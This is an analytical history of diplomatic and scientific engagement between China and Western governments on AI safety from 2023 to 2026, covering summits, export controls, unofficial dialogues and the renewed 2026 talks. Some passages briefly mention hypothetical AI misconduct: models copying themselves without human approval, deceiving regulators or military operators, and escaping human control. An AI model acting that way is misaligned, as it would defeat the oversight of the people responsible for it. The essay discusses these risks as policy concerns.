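On 1 November Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the opening session that China was willing to talk to all sides about regulating AI and called for a system to test and assess it, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that his delegation also wanted developing countries to have a larger say.

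China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak had been pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also affirmed the need to protect human rights, and resolved to identify shared risks and develop their own policies to address them. But they allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and set no limits on the AI systems that anyone could build.

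The next day Sunak said that the people who had opposed inviting China, and those who had thought an agreement with it impossible, "were wrong" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). China had signed the declaration, but the text contained hardly anything that a government could break, so Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word went untested. A critic could say of the human rights passage that the government running the Xinjiang police system had gained respectability by signing it without giving anything up. A supporter could answer that other countries now had a text to quote back at Beijing.

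Sunak reserved a meeting on the second day for "like-minded" governments and AI companies. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. China was not among them. Early reports, including one carried by Rappler, said that no Chinese official had attended the meeting. According to The Japan Times (2023), China's science ministry then announced that Wu had attended, although Britain had not listed him and he did not appear in the group photograph. The ministry would not say why China had stayed out of the testing agreement. Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* mentioned two possible reasons for Britain's silence about Wu: Britain may have wanted to present a united front, or protocol may have been an obstacle,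 since Wu was junior to the others.

The two-day format weakened the leakage argument. China took part in a general discussion of risks, but only the allies joined the testing agreement, which could involve access to unreleased models. Britain never explained why it left Wu off the list. If it did so to avoid more criticism at home, it was also partly conceding the legitimization argument.

### Seoul and the safety institutes

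The pattern continued at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on safe AI. China did not sign, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) noted in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. However, one large Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed a separate set of company pledges. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for identifying and managing the risks of their models by the following summit, in Paris in 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues took Zhipu's signature as a sign that the Chinese private sector was still engaged, although a single company is limited evidence for that.

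China was readier to work through the United Nations. It co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on safe AI in 2024. It also contributed to the scientific report that Sunak had proposed before Bletchley and that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the interim version of May 2024, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

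In November 2024 a group of governments launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. China was not a member. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call China's absence unfortunate. Inviting China was difficult partly because it had no official national institute at the time, though several Chinese organisations did similar work. The network's members later ran a trial of joint testing, using software that two of them had developed. Western governments were thus willing to sign general statements with China but did the practical work without it.

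### Unofficial talks

Scientists went further than their governments. They met in *Track II dialogues*, talks between scholars, former officials or company staff who do not represent their governments. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists. They included Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Ya-Qin Zhang, who had spoken for Baidu when it joined the Partnership on AI in 2018, helped convene the dialogues.

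The first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, ended with a call for coordinated global action. At the next, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. In Venice that September they made three proposals to governments, summarised in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The first was that countries agree how to bring their safety authorities together in an emergency and what minimum precautions each should have in place. The second was a framework to stop developers from continuing with models that reach certain levels of risk. The third was funding for independent research into *verification*, meaning ways to check what developers and governments say about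 AI systems.

AI companies also held their own talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts, some from Tsinghua University, in Geneva in July and October 2023. These talks were confidential, so they are harder to judge than the scientists' published statements. Employees of a leading laboratory know unpublished methods that a diplomat does not, so the leakage argument applies more strongly to them.

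The participants could show that Chinese and Western specialists were able to agree on particular dangers in more detail than ministers had at Bletchley, although no participant could commit a government to anything.

### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council, according to a Chinese account translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

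After the talks in Geneva, the two governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The American account called the talks "candid and constructive" and said that the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. It did not specify the misuse. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of American "restrictions and pressure" on AI, evidently referring to the chip controls. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese government's English website, gave the phrase as "restrictions and repression". The ministry also wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. Both governments agreed that AI brings risks as well as opportunities.

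Neither government had expected much from the first US-China talks on AI. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, said the meeting of mid-level officials was valuable mainly as a precedent. But the governments did not hold a second round while Biden was president, and they did not agree to restart the dialogue until 2026.

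MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. China's list of participants only partly supports this. A diplomat led the Chinese team, but it included people from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The American team included the Commerce Department, which ran the chip controls. RSIS had suggested at the time that AI could not be fully separated from the rest of the relationship, and that the controls would complicate any future talks. That seems at least as good an explanation. China would have objected to the chip controls even if the experts had been better matched, and the Americans themselves chose to raise misuse.

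The only concrete result at the top level came in November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, when Biden and Xi met. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the principle they endorsed, that governments should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had made this commitment in 2022, and an American official had urged China to do the same shortly before Geneva.

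Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an agreement that also keeps AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the quoted words would still allow a country to use AI to sort radar warnings for the officer who makes the decision. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement, and that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already favoured. Still, China had now said publicly what Washington had been asking it to say, and neither side had to reveal anything about how its weapons work.

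### Can safety talks leak technology?

The usual precedent for helping a rival to be safer also comes from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for *permissive action links*, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

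RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* draws two conflicting lessons from this history. American and Soviet specialists already had a record of contact, which helped them cooperate. The United States had no such record with China or Pakistan, and cooperation on the locks faltered with both, even though circumstances tended to favour it. This is a reason to start talking to Chinese AI specialists before a crisis. But American officials also worried that better locks might make Pakistan feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could raise the overall danger.

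RAND thinks that AI safety has the same problem in a worse form. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas many safety methods also make AI more capable or more useful:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers that score higher. A developer can use this to encourage respect for freedom and equality, or loyalty to Communist Party ideology.
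- A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also serve as training material for a model that is meant to carry them out.
- Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. These are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies were under the American controls.

The human feedback example illustrates both objections to engagement, since the same help could strengthen both China's AI industry and its censorship. It is also the weakest example of a leak, because American researchers had published the basic method years earlier. A related reply to the worry about leaks is that China's researchers will eventually discover most of this themselves. RAND accepts that there is some truth in this, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up.

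RAND therefore favours subjects with little technical content, such as how to manage risk, where to set red lines and how to report accidents. The United States might learn more from China than it teaches on some of these subjects. All three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a system might work.

### Which topics rivals can share

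Singer had made a more hopeful case in October 2024, as Britain's new foreign secretary, David Lammy, left for Beijing. Singer argued that neither Britain nor China wants terrorists to build biological weapons with AI, or a model in a military system to deceive its operators, though he did not expect the two governments to agree on human rights or Chinese investment in British infrastructure. He thought the three proposals from Venice were specific enough to act on and unlikely to improve China's military capabilities.

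The case depends on whether China's leaders share these fears. Singer cites a 2024 Communist Party decision that called for oversight of AI safety and linked it to national security. This evidence is ambiguous because Chinese officials use the same word for safety and security, and it can cover the control of political information. His better evidence is that Premier Li Qiang and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called specifically for measures against loss of human control. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground more systematically, in 44 government and company documents from the two countries. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where one would expect a state with China's surveillance system to differ most.

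Singer and RAND disagree less than their tone suggests. Singer also wanted Britain to examine any technical exchange in case it improved Chinese AI, and he ruled out cooperation on China's rules for generated content, which require it to reflect "core socialist values". They differ mainly over verification. Singer wanted governments to fund work on it, while RAND's advice would make them wary of it because it is a technical subject.

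Bucknall and colleagues, including Singer and Bengio, took up that question in April 2025. For each topic, they asked whether working on it with a rival could advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opening for sabotage. They judged that cooperation would be easier on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

| Topic | Example | Main danger | Why it may be manageable |
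|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a rival hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Inspectors check only agreed facts; developers build the tools in the open |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting accidents | Countries bend the standards to their own advantage | The rules record what all sides already know |
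| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre | A rival uses it for other purposes or tampers with it | Simple testing software reveals little |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability also improve it | Tests for bias or false statements are less sensitive |

Their example of the last danger is the instruction to "think step by step". It began as a way to get better answers from a model, and developers later built it into some of their products.

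The case for verification is that inspectors can confirm a claim without discovering anything new. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Similarly, an inspector could confirm that a company used no more computing power than it declared without learning how it trained its model. This works only if engineers can build the necessary tools, and Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for checking the use of computing hardware as still at an early stage. Protocols that record only what both sides already know carry little risk of leaks, but they may also offer little benefit.

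Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating on each topic, so their ranking shows only where talks would be least risky. All four of their tests concern security, and none covers whether joint work would make Chinese surveillance more respectable, which had been Truss's main complaint eighteen months earlier.

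## 2025 and after: retrenchment, then renewed government talks

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It did about as well as o1, a leading OpenAI model of the same kind, on several mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it for free. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

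DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800 chips, the version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for China after the 2022 controls. It put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. They reasoned that if a Chinese team could nearly match OpenAI with inferior chips, perhaps it had only become more efficient because of the shortage. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure that May, though his company was losing sales because of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, had drawn the opposite conclusion in a January essay. He argued that training costs were falling quickly everywhere, so DeepSeek's savings were roughly on trend, and that developers use such savings to train better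 models rather than to buy fewer chips. On this view, efficiency makes each chip more valuable and the controls more important.

The timing supports Amodei's argument, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence of a gap in the first export rule than of a failure in the stricter rule that replaced it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the controls had not prevented a Chinese developer from coming within months of the leading developers.

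R1 also strengthened the case for safety talks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argued in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that foreigners now had more reason to understand how China handles dangers such as AI-assisted work on pathogens, because Chinese models were globally competitive.

### Paris, London and Washington

Three weeks after R1 came out, Vice President J. D. Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul. Evidently referring to China, he warned other governments about cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, such as CCTV cameras and 5G equipment, and said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Vance was worried about what countries would import from China and come to depend on, which is a different concern from the leakage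 argument and not quite the same as the legitimization argument. He also said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, dismissing the main reason Sunak had given for inviting China to Bletchley.

China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the text was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security. It still held an AI dialogue with the Chinese government in May 2025, seven months after Singer had urged it to engage. A meeting of officials gives China less publicity than a summit does, but it also gives outsiders less information for judging the results.

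The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, treated China almost entirely as a rival. The administration wanted to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies, including over standards for face recognition and surveillance. It proposed exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips to keep them out of China. It also proposed controlling the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves. It would sell allies complete packages of American AI, and government testers would evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan did not propose safety talks with China.

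In September 2025 Anthropic restricted access to its models further than the law required. It already refused to offer them in China, but Chinese companies could still use them through subsidiaries abroad. The new rule barred any organisation, wherever it operated, that was majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries such as China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such customers to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also worried about *distillation*, the training of one model on the answers of another.

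Distillation extends the leakage argument to ordinary sales, since a paying customer can use a model's outputs to train another model without seeing the original's code. The ban is a blunt response because it cuts off a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore along with a military supplier, while a determined copier could still buy access through a company with different owners. Anthropic gave up revenue by imposing the ban, but it also competes with the developers it shut out. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use its new model, Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cited.

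The Commerce Department adopted a similar ownership test for the Entity List at the end of September 2025, extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The department had justified the rule on security grounds, but in a trade deal that November, the White House agreed to delay enforcement until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

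### Selling the H20 and the H200

The administration was just as willing to bargain over chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 export limits. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

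On the Commerce Department's measure of computing power, the H20 scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold that the 2023 rule set for chips of its density. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for restricted chips in 2022. The government was therefore choosing to license a chip that its rules still covered, not one that escaped them through a new loophole.

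Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". This was almost the reverse of Sullivan's policy of keeping the largest possible lead, but it addressed the old objection that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market.

Beijing also understood the policy's aim. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the H200's prospects in China were still uncertain in May 2026. In November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" while China built up its own chip industry, which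 he thought was probably many years behind. With so few sales, the H200 has had little chance to make China dependent on US chips or help it catch up.

### What Beijing means by safety

Truss had objected in 2023 to China's presence at a safety summit. In the summer of 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, disputed the idea that China and the West meant the same thing by "safety".

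Colville's main evidence was a set of standards for AI models that China's internet regulator released that March. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and guard against 31 risks. Some of these resemble risks on Western lists, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. No company can legally launch a model in China until the regulator has approved it.

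This matters for the talks because Chinese companies had promised safety testing in a December 2024 pledge, which Singer called "a surprising consensus" with Western developers. Ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the regulator's standards. Western officials who praise the pledge may therefore be partly endorsing tests of whether a chatbot will discuss Taiwan.

Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for minorities. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Three answers to one question are too few to show how common such responses are, but they are what one would expect given the standards. Colville nevertheless thought scientists and officials were right to seek talks on catastrophic risks.

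In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that receives much of its money from Australia's defence department, published a broader indictment with the Human Rights Foundation. Its researchers tested how Chinese models handled politically sensitive images, and used Chinese-language sources to trace how the state was using AI. They summarised the results in The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025):

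- AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, and the rules have created a market for companies that sell censorship tools.
- Chinese models censor sensitive images as well as text.
- The government is funding models in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan in order to monitor what people say in them, including abroad.
- Police, prosecutors, courts and prisons are all adopting AI. It helps to draft indictments, and some prison systems monitor inmates' faces and emotions.

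The image tests are the easiest part for outsiders to repeat. Documents are good evidence of what officials want and what companies sell, but weaker evidence of how often a prison uses its emotion monitor. Human Rights Watch had the same difficulty with the Xinjiang police app. ASPI also blamed commercial incentives, and warned that companies in democracies could follow the same path if governments did not intervene. It wanted democracies to restrict exports of surveillance technology and refuse to buy politically filtered models, neither of which would prevent talks about pathogens or runaway AI.

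The best answer to these critics is the Carnegie study, which drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It covers the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched alongside the Paris summit as their counterpart to the Western safety institutes. The association has no visible role in testing models itself. It links existing bodies, with Tsinghua University at the centre, and mainly represents China abroad. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the computer scientist from the unofficial dialogues; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet.

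Singer and colleagues trace the association to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. Invitations to Bletchley and other international forums helped make their concern a respectable subject for policy in China. Western engagement therefore conferred legitimacy, as its critics feared, but some of that legitimacy went to people who wanted their own government to take catastrophic risks seriously. Refusing to meet them would have put that benefit at risk.

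It is much less certain how much these experts can change. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association largely to gain a place in global discussions, while its priority at home remained economic growth. They had found no strict safety testing of advanced models as a result. Some member bodies check both whether a model could help make dangerous chemicals and whether its answers harm China's image. A foreign institute that works with them therefore cannot easily support one kind of test without encountering the other, though it can at least specify which kind it is discussing.

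### Researchers kept working together

Official hostility had a smaller effect on joint research than one might expect. Will Knight, writing in WIRED in January 2026, counted the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. He found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. The number rose by 5 per cent, but the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent because the conference grew faster.

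Longer-term data suggest that American and Chinese AI researchers gradually separated. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US-China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. A professor at an American public university told the same publication that the school now had trouble finding any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, China's two best-known universities. Scientists blamed visa restrictions and the China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that had mostly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage.

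Most Chinese researchers who had already moved to the United States stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This counts against the version of the leakage argument in which America trains its rival's scientists. But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, so a simple count understates the effect a few departures can have. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models, so America has benefited too.

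The sample excludes researchers who never came to the United States. Chinese institutions' share of the leading researchers at NeurIPS rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more of China's talented researchers now stay at home.

The NeurIPS handbook published on 23 March 2026 barred papers from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a government database that included Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. These companies were on the US Entity List, but that had never prevented them from publishing. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott and withdrew travel funding. Four days later the organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and said the ban covered only a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

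The Wire China reported that the China Association for Science and Technology kept up its boycott anyway and would not count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when assessing scientists. Some researchers decided not to submit papers because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect". The ban lasted less than a week, but it gave Chinese officials a good argument for building up their own conferences.

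### The governments start talking again

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI, two years after the single round in Geneva. The mood had changed partly because of Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks that Anthropic had released to selected users that April. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) reported that Bessent wanted common practices to keep such models away from "non-state bad actors". He also called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead.

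Trump and Xi met twice more that autumn, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Meeting in 2026 | What they agreed on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold talks between the two governments | Topics and participants |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November; a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each side must tell the other |
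| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account | Which operations count as "major", and how anyone would check |

In September the two governments published different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for all AI, and said both leaders had agreed to adopt the term. China's State Council called it an AI dialogue (both texts are quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also disagreed on substance. China had long wanted the United Nations to lead global AI governance, but Michael Kratsios, who had warned MIT about Chinese companies in 2019 and was now Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*,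 2026).

An incident channel could be useful even without shared rules. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Xiao proposed narrow measures: exchanges on testing, joint exercises, agreed terms and a means of reporting incidents. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, collected these and other Chinese views in its newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But a channel helps only if officials know when to use it, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made this clear.

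American opinion on the talks did not follow party lines. Two senators, the Democrat Andy Kim and the Republican James Lankford, told Semafor that they were open to a dialogue or supported one. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was wary because he thought it would probably involve "intellectual property theft". Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said that talking to Chinese officials is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu and Blumenthal could both be right, since both sides learn from talks. The risk depends largely on the topic. Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. RAND had considered such methods risky to share.

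Washington tightened its chip controls while the talks continued. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters would need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The newspaper linked the rule to espionage allegations surrounding Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia that month. Nvidia had said its board had no reason to think company secrets were compromised, and China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless.

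The summit went ahead despite the rule. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". This covers more than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is looser, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds would also count as involved. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the summit Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

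Human rights were not visibly part of these talks. The White House's summary of the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Iran, aircraft and poultry but mentions neither human rights nor AI. In September both governments said the dialogue was about risks, benefits and incidents. Bessent's plans for it in November concerned testing, human control and alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders may have raised individual cases in private, but in Geneva in 2024 American officials had at least complained publicly about China's misuse of AI.
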